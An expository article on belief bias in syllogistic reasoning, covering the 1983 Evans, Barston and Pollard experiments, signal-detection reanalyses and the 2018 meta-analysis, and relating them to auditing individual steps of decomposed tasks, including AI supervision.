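# Belief bias and judging whether a conclusion follows: can evaluators set aside how plausible it is?

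## Judging whether an answer follows, and the 1983 experiments

Belief bias is the tendency to let a conclusion's plausibility affect the judgment of whether it follows from its premises. Psychologists usually study it by giving people short arguments, telling them to treat the premises as true, and asking whether the conclusion follows. People say yes too often when they believe the conclusion and no too often when they disbelieve it, although the question isn't about their beliefs. Brand, Riesterer and Ragni (2021), in *Unifying Models for Belief and Syllogistic Reasoning*, report that researchers have replicated the effect repeatedly over many decades.

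Belief bias matters wherever someone has to check reasoning rather than facts. Examples include a teacher marking a proof, a referee reading a methods section, and a person or AI model checking one step of a long analysis while others check the rest. These checkers are most useful when an answer looks right but the argument does not support it, and those are also the cases where belief bias leads them to make mistakes.

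### Validity, soundness and plausibility

*Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: all toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid because its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, whatever their subject. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, so the toaster argument is unsound. Its conclusion is also highly implausible. Plausibility, which psychologists often call "believability", is how likely a conclusion seems from background knowledge alone.

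The same encyclopedia entry gives an example of the opposite problem: all popes live at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope. All three sentences were true when the entry was written, but the argument is invalid because a gardener living at the Vatican would also satisfy the premises. The flaw is easy to miss here but obvious in an argument with the same form and a false conclusion: all basketballs are round; the Earth is round; so the Earth is a basketball.

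The toaster and pope arguments are both conflict items, meaning arguments whose validity and plausibility point to opposite verdicts. The toaster argument is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion, while the pope argument is invalid but has a believable one. Only conflict items can show which of the two properties a judge is responding to, because on every other item a judge who ignores the argument and reports whether the conclusion sounds true will be correct.

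### Auditing one step of a decomposed task

Some tasks are too big for one person to check, and one response is to split them. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on this idea, describes the aim as solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who mostly do not see the whole. The result is a decomposition tree, with the original question at the top and its subquestions below, each of which may have subquestions of its own. Every question is a node, the subquestions directly beneath it are its children, and whoever answers a node builds the answer from the children's answers. The idea also appears in current plans for supervising AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) names decomposition into subtasks that are easier to supervise as one way to get a usable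 training signal on work that people judge badly as a whole.

A step audit checks whether one node's answer follows from its children's answers, taking those answers as given. An auditor who notices that a child's answer is false should still take it as given, because that answer is audited separately further down the tree or, if it has no children, needs to be checked against the world. If all the bottom answers are true and every step is valid, the top answer must be true. So when the top answer is false, either a bottom answer is false or a step does not follow, and separate verdicts on each step show people where to look. An auditor who fails a valid step because a child's answer looked wrong puts the fault at the wrong node, and passing an invalid step because its answer looked right adds nothing to a quick look at the answer.

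That second auditor has an excuse, because there is often little else to judge by in the middle of a tree of subtasks. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), which presents a method for training AI agents that hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves, notes that people can usually verify the final outcome by testing the code or looking up the fact, but that the subtasks an agent invents along the way rarely come with any ground truth.

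A small node shows the possible cases. The question is which river is longer, the Nile or the Thames.

| Child answers | Node's answer | Does it follow? | Is it plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nile is about 6,650 km long; the Thames is about 350 km long | The Nile | Yes | Yes |
| The Nile is about 250 km long; the Thames is about 350 km long | The Thames | Yes | No |
| The Nile crosses several countries; the Thames stays in one | The Nile | No | Yes |
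| The Nile crosses several countries; the Thames stays in one | The Thames | No | No |

The step in the second row should pass. Its absurd answer comes from the false child answer about the Nile, which that child's own audit should catch. A valid step can reach a false answer only if at least one child answer is false. The third row is more likely to mislead an evaluator because every statement in it is true. The step is still invalid, since the number of countries a river crosses does not determine its length. The Rhine crosses several countries but is far shorter than the Volga, which never leaves Russia.

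Strictly, even the first row leaves out a premise, that 6,650 is more than 350. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem with "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married", which logicians often rescue by supplying the missing premise that bachelors are unmarried. Step auditors have to supply premises like these all the time, or they would fail nearly every step. But they can also supply "rivers that cross more countries are longer" without noticing, most easily when they already accept the answer.

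Many real nodes are also less clear-cut than either river case, because the children supply evidence for the parent but don't prove it. Bowkis and colleagues describe aggregation-level failures, in which each piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty but the overall assessment is wrong, because whoever combined the pieces misjudged how correlated their errors are. The fault is then entirely in the step from children to parent. The classic experiments on belief bias leave out such cases. They use strict deduction, where "follows" has an exact meaning and each problem has one right answer, which should make the judge's job easier.

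### The materials

Psychologists had been publishing on belief and logic since 1928, but Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) argued in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* that much of that work was weak. They objected that some studies reported small effects without significance tests, others used badly worded problems or left other causes of error uncontrolled, and some had the same people rate believability and judge validity in one session, so one task could influence the other. Their paper set the pattern for most later research.

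A more serious challenge came from Revlin and his co-workers, who had argued that most of the apparent bias came from misread premises. People who hear that all A are B often take it to mean that all B are A. Familiar content can prevent this mistake, since nobody concludes from "all dogs are animals" that all animals are dogs. So people might reason logically from both believable and unbelievable materials and still give different answers, because they understood the premises differently. When Revlin's group controlled for this, participants were right 83 percent of the time when logic and belief agreed and more than 67 percent when they conflicted, so any bias was weak.

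Evans and colleagues thought those numbers overstated the participants' reasoning ability. Revlin's problems were mostly valid, and they offered several conclusions to choose from. In one, the premises were that no US governors belong to the Harem Club and that some Arabian sheikhs do. The correct choice, that some Arabian sheikhs are not US governors, is also true in reality, so participants could pick it without overcoming a belief.

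Their own problems closed these gaps. Each had a single conclusion to accept or reject, half of the conclusions were valid, and the premises used only "no" and "some". Both kinds of statement stay true when reversed: if no A are B, then no B are A, and if some C are B, then some B are C. A person who reversed a premise would therefore not introduce an error.

In the basic valid form, the premises are "no A are B" and "some C are B", and the conclusion is "some C are not A". This follows because the Cs that are B cannot be A. The invalid form keeps the premises but reverses the conclusion to "some A are not C", which does not follow because every A might also be a C. Evans and colleagues chose terms that made the conclusion sound true in one order and false in the other. The cigarette problems are an example.

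| Premises | "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" (believable) | "Some cigarettes are not addictive" (unbelievable) |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are | Valid | Invalid |
| No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are | Invalid | Valid |

Each conclusion thus appears once as valid and once as invalid, in the same words. The conclusion in the lower left cell is believable but invalid, because the premises allow every addictive thing in the world to be an expensive cigarette. Seeing this requires imagining a world quite unlike the real one, and someone who knows that heroin and coffee are addictive has little reason to try.

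To check that the conclusions were as believable or unbelievable as intended, the experimenters asked 32 people who took no part in the reasoning task to rate them from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). "Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs" averaged 6.44, and "Some police dogs are not highly trained" averaged 2.75. The two cigarette conclusions averaged 6.25 and 2.81. The ratings for a pair about vitamin tablets and nutritional things were closer, at 5.75 and 3.81. The believable conclusions were rated near the top of the scale, but the unbelievable ones averaged only about a point below its midpoint, so the students in the reasoning task saw conclusions that were dubious rather than preposterous. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, the tendency to reject an unbelievable conclusion may have been weaker than the tendency to accept a believable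 one.

To make the task less artificial, the experimenters put the premises in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper items on current affairs. The topics were police dogs, aid to poor countries, smoking, and wealth and hard work. The police-dog passage states, among remarks about guard dogs and public worry, that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are. Participants then judged whether, if the passage was true, it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. It does not follow, because all the highly trained dogs could be police dogs, with the vicious ones making up the rest of the force.

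Students were clearly instructed to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer yes only if they judged that the conclusion necessarily followed from it. They were also told to take their time and be sure of their answer before giving it.

### Three experiments

The first experiment had 24 participants, all undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic with no experience of such problems. Each judged four passages, one of each type. Sixty-four students took part in the second experiment and 32 in the third. The table gives the acceptance rate, the share of judgments in which students called the argument valid.

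| Experiment in Evans and colleagues | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

A perfect judge would produce 100, 100, 0 and 0 across a row, and someone who judged by belief alone would produce 100, 0, 100 and 0. In the first experiment the students came much closer to the second pattern. When the conclusion was believable, validity made no difference, and 22 of the 24 students accepted the argument whether it was valid or not. When the conclusion was unbelievable, 46 percent accepted the valid argument and 8 percent accepted the invalid one. Overall, students gave the right verdict on 92 percent of the items where logic and belief agreed, but on only 27 percent of the items where they conflicted,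 which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In their second experiment, Evans and colleagues tested several other possible explanations for the bias. The passages might have distracted students from the two sentences that mattered, so one group of 16 saw the premises without the surrounding story. Having to justify each answer might have distorted the answers, so a second group did not have to, and a third talked while they worked instead of explaining themselves afterwards. The fourth group repeated the original procedure. The experimenters also varied the order of the terms in the conclusion, because other researchers had shown that people prefer some orders regardless of logic. None of these changes made a reliable difference. Students in all four groups favoured believable conclusions, and overall they were right on 87 percent of the items where logic and belief agreed and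 48 percent of the items where they conflicted.

Of the four groups, the bare-premises group is closest to a step auditor, who sees child answers and a parent answer without surrounding prose. Those students accepted 44 percent of the invalid but believable arguments, against 63 percent in the group that followed the original procedure. This may hint at a weaker bias, but with 16 people in each group the difference is only three students, and it was not statistically significant. The bare-premises group accepted only 6 percent of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so belief clearly affected their judgments even without surrounding prose.

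Students in the earlier experiments could have looked logical by matching words instead of reasoning, because "some" applied to the same term in the premise and the conclusion in every valid problem and in no invalid one. To test this, the third experiment had each student judge eight problems, half of them rewritten so that both terms of the conclusion had the same grammatical position in the premises, which made matching useless. Students did equally well on both kinds of problem, so their sensitivity to validity, though modest, was real.

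The third experiment also changed the instructions, and its result matters most for anyone hoping to solve the problem with a clearly worded rubric. Sceptics could still object that people seldom have to judge strict necessity in daily life, so students might have thought they were being asked whether the conclusion was reasonable. The experimenters therefore told students to decide whether the conclusion followed logically from the information in the passage "and this information only", and said it was very important to assume that every statement was true. Students were to say yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed, and the experimenters repeated that sentence at the very end of the instructions. Students then judged 43 percent of the conflict items correctly. For items where belief and logic agreed, the paper's text reports 97 percent, but its table of acceptance rates implies about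 92. Either way, a gap of about fifty points remained. Evans and colleagues concluded that if such students are failing to accept the logical task, it is because they are unable to.

The experiments used small samples of untrained students at one institution and a single family of syllogisms, and no condition used conclusions that people neither believed nor disbelieved. The effect went in the same direction in every group, but its exact size is not very reliable. Acceptance of invalid arguments with believable conclusions fell from 92 percent in the first experiment to 66 percent in the second, and nothing in the design obviously explains the drop.

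In all three experiments, belief also made more difference to invalid arguments than to valid ones. In the first, believability raised acceptance by 84 points for invalid arguments and by 46 for valid ones. In the third, the increases were 61 and 38 points, and the difference between them just missed statistical significance. Researchers have studied this interaction between logic and belief extensively ever since, according to *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*. The main dispute is still whether belief weakens people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones or only changes how readily they say yes.

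### What the students said while reasoning

Evans and colleagues recorded 104 students explaining their answers, some while they worked and some afterwards. They scored each recording on whether the student mentioned both of the relevant premises and whether the student brought in anything irrelevant, either from elsewhere in the passage or from general knowledge.

On valid but unbelievable problems, students' answers were closely related to what they said. Among students who correctly accepted the argument, 68 percent had cited both premises and 26 percent had brought in irrelevant material. Among those who rejected it, 19 percent had cited both premises and 63 percent had brought in irrelevant material. Students who cited both premises accepted the argument 79 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those who did not.

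Students who mentioned both premises still accepted invalid but believable arguments 70 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the other students. A supervisor often has only an auditor's written reason to go by, and this result suggests that a yes that quotes the child answers is hardly more reliable than one that ignores them.

People who think aloud may be justifying a decision that they reached some other way. In earlier work by Evans and Wason on a different puzzle, solvers gave logical-sounding reasons for answers that came from a bias. To get closer to the reasoning itself, Evans, Barston and Pollard looked at the order in which the 48 students who had thought aloud mentioned the premises and the conclusion. In about 40 percent of cases, the student mentioned the conclusion but never a premise. In a little under 30 percent, the student began with the conclusion and then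 turned to a premise. The student went from the premises to the conclusion in only about a quarter of cases, and this share was the same for believable and unbelievable problems.

Students who started from the premises made fewer errors. On valid but unbelievable problems, students who mentioned only the conclusion wrongly followed their belief 70 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those who began with the conclusion and moved on to the premises, and 30 percent for those who began with the premises. Invalid but believable problems were harder for all three groups, with error rates of 73, 78 and 54 percent respectively, so even the students who began with the premises accepted more than half of these invalid arguments. Evans and colleagues interpreted the records as partly an honest trace of the students' reasoning and partly rationalisation, which seems fair. The students were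 not assigned to an order, so better reasoners may simply have been more inclined to start with the premises.

In the second experiment, six of the recorded students accepted an argument that was both invalid and unbelievable, so belief did not cause their error. All six had cited both premises, and none had mentioned anything irrelevant. They seem to have put their beliefs aside, as the experimenters asked, and then made a mistake in the logic. Checking a step requires both setting beliefs aside and reasoning correctly, and these students had only the first skill, which most of the others lacked.

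A reviewer of the paper raised a problem that also applies to step audits. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so students who rejected such arguments may have been objecting to an odd premise rather than the conclusion. The recordings suggest otherwise. Most students began these problems with the conclusion, and of those who worked forward from the premises, odd or not, 70 percent accepted the argument.

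The third experiment gave each student two valid but unbelievable problems, one in each layout, which allowed a crude test of whether some people can put belief aside and others cannot. By the paper's count, 16 students accepted the argument in the first layout, and 9 of them accepted the one in the second. Of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second. Success on one problem therefore barely predicted success on the other. Two problems per person is thin evidence, but Evans and colleagues took it to mean that logic and belief compete within each reasoner from one problem to the next.

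Barston's doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning* (1986), grew out of this work. She labelled the three patterns of talk forward, backward and conclusion-based reasoning, with belief bias rising in that order. In two further experiments, she gave students similar material but asked them to produce a conclusion instead of judging one, and found no belief bias. She was cautious about this result because other researchers had by then found the bias in that task, and she suspected that it needs stronger beliefs to appear than her material involved.

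## Does belief weaken the ability to tell valid from invalid, or only move the threshold?

The students in the 1983 experiments accepted many invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Belief may have made them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or it may only have lowered their threshold, meaning how strong an argument had to seem before they called it valid. Psychologists call a change in this threshold a response bias.

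If belief only moves an auditor's threshold for accepting a step, a supervisor who knows how far it moves can correct the verdicts. Similarly, if a teacher gives every essay five points too many, a head of department can raise the pass mark by five points, because the essays are still in the right order. But if belief takes away the auditor's ability to see whether a step follows, the verdicts no longer contain that information, just as no adjustment can repair marks that have almost nothing to do with quality. The supervisor then has to change what the auditor sees or find another auditor.

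### The interaction index

For about three decades, most psychologists approached the question through a single number, the interaction index. It is the gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable, minus the same gap when the conclusion is believable:

index = (valid unbelievable − invalid unbelievable) − (valid believable − invalid believable)

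For the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, the index is (46 − 8) − (92 − 92), or 38 points. A positive index seems to mean that people reason better when they disbelieve the conclusion. Researchers found positive indices so regularly that they came to treat this pattern as a basic fact that any theory of belief bias had to explain (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*).

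The index subtracts percentages, so it is accurate only if a ten-point gap reflects the same ability everywhere on the scale. Trippas and colleagues describe a judge who accepts 75 percent of valid arguments and 25 percent of invalid ones. Suppose this judge becomes readier to say "valid" but no better or worse at reasoning. The index stays the same only if both rates rise equally, say to 90 and 40 percent. Another rise of the same size would give 105 and 55 percent, which is impossible, so the gap must eventually narrow even though the judge's ability has not changed.

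Memory researchers often scored recognition by subtracting the share of new items that people wrongly recognised from the share of old items that they correctly recognised. This score also assumes that the two rates rise by equal amounts. Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, note that this assumption rarely holds in memory research.

### Argument strength, thresholds and d′

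Signal detection theory, long used to study perception, describes more realistically how the two rates move together. In the reasoning version, each argument gives the judge an impression of how well the conclusion follows, called argument strength. Valid arguments tend to seem stronger than invalid ones, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The standard model represents the strengths of valid and invalid arguments as two overlapping bell curves. The judge says "valid" whenever an argument's strength exceeds the threshold.

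The distance between the two curves is the judge's discriminability. The farther apart the curves are, the better a threshold between them can separate valid arguments from invalid ones, and no threshold can separate them if the curves coincide. Lowering the threshold raises both acceptance rates, but by different amounts, because a bell curve is higher in the middle than at the edges.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the acceptance rate for valid arguments against the rate for invalid ones as the judge's threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. It runs from the corner where the judge accepts nothing to the corner where the judge accepts everything. A judge who cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones stays on the diagonal between these corners, and a better judge's curve bows further above it. A change of threshold moves the judge along one curve, while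 a change in ability puts the judge on a different curve. The interaction index relies on the implicit assumption that ROC curves are straight lines parallel to the diagonal, whereas signal detection theory predicts that they bend.

Experimenters need several points to see the shape of the curve, so they ask for confidence ratings, typically on a scale from 1, "very sure invalid", to 6, "very sure valid". Counting only the sixes as acceptances shows what a very strict judge would have accepted, counting fives and sixes shows the same for a slightly less strict judge, and so on down the scale. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve.

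If the two bell curves have equal spread, a single pair of acceptance rates is enough to calculate discriminability, which then goes by the name d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance of valid) − z(acceptance of invalid)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z of 50 percent is 0, z of 84 percent is about 1, and z of 16 percent is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of argument apart. The threshold is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. A threshold of 0 lies halfway between the curves and favours neither answer. Negative values are lenient and positive values are strict.

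A judge with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold accepts 69 percent of valid arguments and 31 percent of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the same judge lowers the threshold by one standard deviation for believable conclusions, the rates become 93 and 69 percent, a gap of 24 points. The interaction index is 14 points, although the judge discriminates equally well in both cases. Trippas and colleagues point out that collecting more data would only make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion that belief affects discrimination.

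### The 1983 results recalculated

The table sets the acceptance rates from the third 1983 experiment beside the values of d′ and the threshold that they imply.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of valid arguments | 91% (z = 1.34) | 53% (z = 0.08) |
| Acceptance of invalid arguments | 67% (z = 0.44) | 6% (z = −1.55) |
| d′ | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| Threshold | −0.89 | +0.74 |

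The threshold moved by more than one and a half standard deviations. It was so low for believable conclusions that the average invalid argument passed, and so high for unbelievable ones that the average valid argument only just passed.

But d′ was also much lower for believable conclusions. The other two experiments show the same pattern: d′ was 0 for believable conclusions and 1.31 for unbelievable ones in the first, and 0.67 and 1.43 in the second. So the 1983 interaction remains when d′ replaces the interaction index. On these figures, belief both moved the threshold and weakened the students' ability to tell valid from invalid.

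That conclusion may not be reliable, because each rate comes from only 64 judgments, two from each student. The 6 percent for invalid, unbelievable arguments represents four acceptances. With eight, d′ would have been about 1.2 instead of 1.6. If the judgments were all independent, the gap of 0.73 between the two values of d′ would have a standard error of about 0.40 and would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap went the same way in all three experiments, which makes chance a less convincing explanation, but each estimate is still rough.

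The rates also pool the answers of many students, which is a less obvious problem because a group's d′ can differ from the d′ of every person in it. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people who both have a d′ of 1. One is strict and accepts 31 percent of valid arguments and 7 percent of invalid ones. The other is lenient and accepts 84 percent and 50 percent. Their average rates are about 57 and 28 percent, which give a d′ of 0.76. The pooled figure is too low because the average of two points on a bowed curve lies below the curve.

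If students' thresholds varied more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling their answers would create a gap in d′ that no individual student had. If thresholds varied more for unbelievable conclusions, pooling could hide a real gap. Pooling is unlikely to explain the whole 1983 gap, because lowering a true d′ of 1.63 to 0.90 would require thresholds for believable conclusions to have a standard deviation of about 1.5, with no variation for unbelievable ones. We can't tell from the 1983 data how much pooling contributed, because each student gave only one or two answers of each type, too few to estimate an individual d′.

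### The dispute over what belief changes

Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000) were the first to challenge the index with a full alternative model, in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*. In their multinomial model, a judge either detects whether an argument is valid and answers correctly, or fails to detect it and guesses. The model has no scale of argument strength. Belief can affect the chance of detection, which represents reasoning ability, or the tendency to guess "valid", which represents response bias.

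If students detect valid and invalid arguments equally often, the third 1983 experiment implies that they detected the status of 24 percent of the arguments with believable conclusions and guessed "valid" on 88 percent of the rest. For unbelievable conclusions, they detected 47 percent and guessed "valid" on 11 percent of the rest. But one type of argument may well be easier to detect than the other, and in that case many combinations of detection and guessing rates fit the data. For example, the rates for believable conclusions fit a group that detects 73 percent of valid arguments and no invalid ones as well as they fit a group that detects no valid arguments and 26 percent of invalid ones.

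In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, Klauer and colleagues concluded that standard belief-bias data were too sparse to choose between the competing accounts, and they then ran experiments with more elaborate designs. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) reports that these experiments led Klauer's group to the view that belief affects both reasoning and response bias.

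Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged this position in 2010. They pointed out that the multinomial model, like the index, assumes a straight ROC curve, and they collected confidence ratings to test that assumption. The ROC curves were bent, as signal detection theory predicts, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve, with the believable points further towards the lenient end. They concluded that belief bias is only a response bias, and that the supposed effect on reasoning came from an unsuitable measure. If they were right, nearly every theory of belief bias was trying to explain an effect on reasoning that did not exist.

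Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that bent curves do not rule out a model of detection and guessing. People use rating scales differently, and someone who has detected that an argument is valid may still tick "fairly sure". A model that allows for this can produce a bent curve from ratings even if those ratings don't reflect a graded scale of strength. Their revised model fitted Dube's data better than the signal detection model did, and in it belief affected reasoning as well as response bias. Dube and his colleagues responded with simulations that same year, arguing that the revised model fitted better only because it was flexible enough to fit almost anything.

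By this stage, the answer depended on which of the two models a researcher preferred, so a test that relied on neither was valuable. In a forced-choice task, people see a valid and an invalid argument and must pick the valid one. They don't judge each argument separately, so a general readiness to say "valid" cannot help them when the two conclusions are equally believable. If belief only moves the threshold, people should pick the valid argument equally often whether both conclusions are believable or both are unbelievable.

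Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, ran five forced-choice experiments. In the first two, people saw both arguments at once, and the researchers unexpectedly found no evidence of belief bias. In the third, they changed the display so that only one set of premises was visible, and belief affected reasoning in that experiment and the remaining two. Belief can therefore affect reasoning even when thresholds play no part, but whether it does depends on how the arguments are displayed. Seeing two complete arguments side by side may encourage people to compare their structures, while seeing a single set of premises may leave them to deal with each argument in turn.

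Other work by the same group suggested that both sides were partly right. *The neural correlates of belief bias* summarizes an earlier study led by Dries Trippas, which found that belief consistently moved the threshold but affected accuracy only under certain conditions, such as complex syllogisms and unlimited time. In the 2014 study on fluency, Trippas and colleagues gave 76 students 64 syllogisms each, estimated a separate curve for each student, and found that belief reliably affected accuracy. Average discriminability was 0.57 for believable conclusions and 0.76 for unbelievable ones. The thresholds differed far more, at −0.62 for believable conclusions and +0.14 for unbelievable ones.

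### The 2018 meta-analysis

The 2018 paper by Trippas and colleagues is the largest attempt to settle the matter. Kellen, who had defended the multinomial approach in 2011, and Dube, who had attacked it, both co-wrote the paper. The team gathered the raw answers from 22 datasets, 18 of them already published, in which a total of 993 participants judged syllogisms and rated their confidence. Conditions varied and included time limits, different instructions and hard-to-read type.

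To avoid the pooling problem, they used a hierarchical model, which gives each person, each logical form and each study its own values. The model also assumes that people are similar enough for the answers of the whole group to sharpen the estimate for each individual. It did not force the two bell curves to have the same spread, so the researchers measured discriminability with d_a, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads. With M for a curve's average strength and S for its standard deviation, their formula is:

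d_a = √2 × (M_valid − M_invalid) / √(S_valid² + S_invalid²)

Their estimate of d_a was 0.62 for believable conclusions (95 percent credible interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). A 95 percent credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, given the model and the data. The two intervals mostly overlap. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. It was 7.34 in favour of the true values differing by no more than 0.01, which they describe as substantial evidence.

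Belief still had a large effect on the answers. On the model's scale of argument strength, where each person's lowest and highest cut-offs were fixed at 0 and 1, valid arguments averaged 1.05 when their conclusions were believable and 0.79 when they were unbelievable. For invalid arguments, the averages were 0.62 and 0.32. Relative to people's cut-offs, a believable conclusion raised an argument by almost 0.3, whether or not it was valid, and validity raised it by about 0.45. Belief therefore had about three fifths as much effect as validity in these studies.

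The meta-analysis also helps to explain the earlier disagreement. Dube and his co-workers had found that the strengths of valid arguments varied more than those of invalid ones, which would make d′ unreliable and require researchers to repeat decades of yes-or-no experiments with confidence ratings. The hierarchical model gave almost equal spreads, with ratios of 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones. When the meta-analysts pooled people within each study, as earlier work had done, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21 and its interval no longer included 1. The unequal spread was largely a product of pooling, so researchers can use d′ on the old data as long as they model individual differences.

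A new experiment tested whether the two spreads are equal without using confidence ratings. If they are, people should be as good at finding one valid argument among several invalid ones as at finding one invalid argument among several valid ones. The experiment gave 125 people, recruited online, abstract arguments in sets of two, three or four. They found the valid argument 64, 43 and 38 percent of the time, respectively, and the invalid one 60, 43 and 34 percent of the time. These rates were close enough to support equal spreads, but they were low compared with the 50, 33 and 25 percent expected from guessing.

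The result on belief has limits. The 22 sets came mostly from two research groups, and none came from Klauer's experiments, in which people judged as few as eight syllogisms each. Trippas and colleagues suggest that the difference in how many syllogisms people judged may explain part of the disagreement. The Bayes factor supports a difference near zero for the average person, but each credible interval is about 0.3 wide, so a modest loss of ability is still possible. Reasoners also differ from one another. In one large study, the stronger ones were clearly worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when conclusions were believable. This matters for audits, since supervisors will presumably choose strong reasoners as auditors.

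### Is it the threshold that moves?

Even if belief doesn't affect how well people tell valid from invalid arguments, the extra acceptances of believable conclusions could have more than one explanation. People may lower their threshold for accepting a believable conclusion, or they may keep the threshold fixed while believability makes valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount. These accounts are mathematically identical in ordinary signal detection theory, because lowering the threshold changes the answers in the same way as raising the perceived strength of all the arguments.

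Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to determine whether belief weakens the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments or only moves the threshold for calling an argument valid. In their first experiment, 38 students judged a mixture of believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the second, one group of 40 saw only believable conclusions and another of 39 saw only unbelievable ones. The researchers reasoned that if belief only makes arguments seem stronger, people who see one kind of conclusion should adjust their threshold to it, and the two groups should answer alike.

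They did not answer alike, and the bias was about as large as in the mixed experiment.

| Experiment in Stephens and colleagues | Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mixed) | Believable | 83% | 56% |
| 1 (mixed) | Unbelievable | 71% | 37% |
| 2 (separate groups) | Believable | 82% | 58% |
| 2 (separate groups) | Unbelievable | 75% | 34% |

In both experiments, the interaction index was statistically significant. However, when the researchers fitted a signal detection model that included the confidence ratings, assuming equal discriminability for believable and unbelievable conclusions did not make the fit noticeably worse, while assuming equal thresholds made it much worse. The same group, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, published the work in a journal in 2019 as *Belief bias is response bias*, a title that states their conclusion.

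The evidence that belief moves the threshold is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't reduce ability. All the students first worked through two valid and two invalid practice problems with abstract content, and they could have formed a fixed idea of what a valid argument feels like. If they kept to that idea, and some arguments seemed stronger because of their conclusions, the two groups would have different acceptance rates without any change of threshold.

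The finding of equal discriminability also depends partly on the model. Applied to the rates in the table, the simple formula for d′ gives similar values for believable and unbelievable conclusions in the first experiment (0.80 and 0.89). In the second, it gives 0.71 for believable and 1.09 for unbelievable conclusions, although the model, using all the ratings, showed no difference. Stephens and colleagues fitted the model to each group's combined answers, so the warning about pooling also applies here.

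A supervisor who only wants to correct the verdicts does not need to know whether a believable conclusion lowers the threshold for accepting an argument or makes the argument seem stronger. Either way, valid and invalid arguments with believable conclusions gain the same advantage, and the same adjustment removes it. The supervisor could collect confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts and require a higher rating to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable.

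### How much a corrected threshold would help

The larger problem is that discriminability was low for both believable and unbelievable conclusions. With a d_a of 0.65, about the middle of the two 2018 estimates, a neutral threshold lies 0.325 standard deviations from the centre of each bell curve, so about 63 percent of each curve is on the correct side. An unbiased judge would therefore be right on about 63 percent of the arguments, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

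The published estimates of d_a may be too low. Putting the averages and standard deviations that Trippas and colleagues report into their own formula gives a d_a of about 0.89 for believable conclusions and 0.96 for unbelievable ones, each larger than the published value by a factor of √2. The same mismatch appears in the other versions of the model that they report, so the published values seem to omit the √2. Correcting this would hardly affect the comparison between believable and unbelievable conclusions, but it would raise the unbiased judge's score to 67 or 68 percent.

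The table below shows what correcting the threshold would achieve for believable conclusions, using the published d_a of about 0.65. The biased threshold, −0.62, is the average from the 2014 study of 76 students. The last column assumes equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments.

| Threshold for believable conclusions | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased (−0.62) | 83% | 62% | 61% |
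| Corrected (0) | 63% | 37% | 63% |

The correction prevents many of the false passes, the errors that belief bias makes most common on plausible answers. But it also makes the judge fail many more valid arguments, and overall accuracy rises by only two points. Correcting the threshold changes which errors the judge makes, but it cannot improve the judge's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

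How well people tell valid from invalid arguments depends heavily on the material. In the meta-analysis, 21 of the 22 data sets used the same 16 logical forms. The other used simple syllogisms, and people judged those almost perfectly. Steps in a real decomposition could be easier or harder than the usual laboratory syllogism, so a supervisor would have to measure how well an auditor tells valid from invalid steps of the same kind, using steps whose validity the supervisor already knows.

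## How belief enters the judgment

Acceptance rates and thresholds show which arguments people accept, but not how they reach their answers. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of that process, which differ mainly over when belief has its effect. Belief may act before any reasoning starts, decide the answer when reasoning is inconclusive, or influence the reasoning while it is under way.

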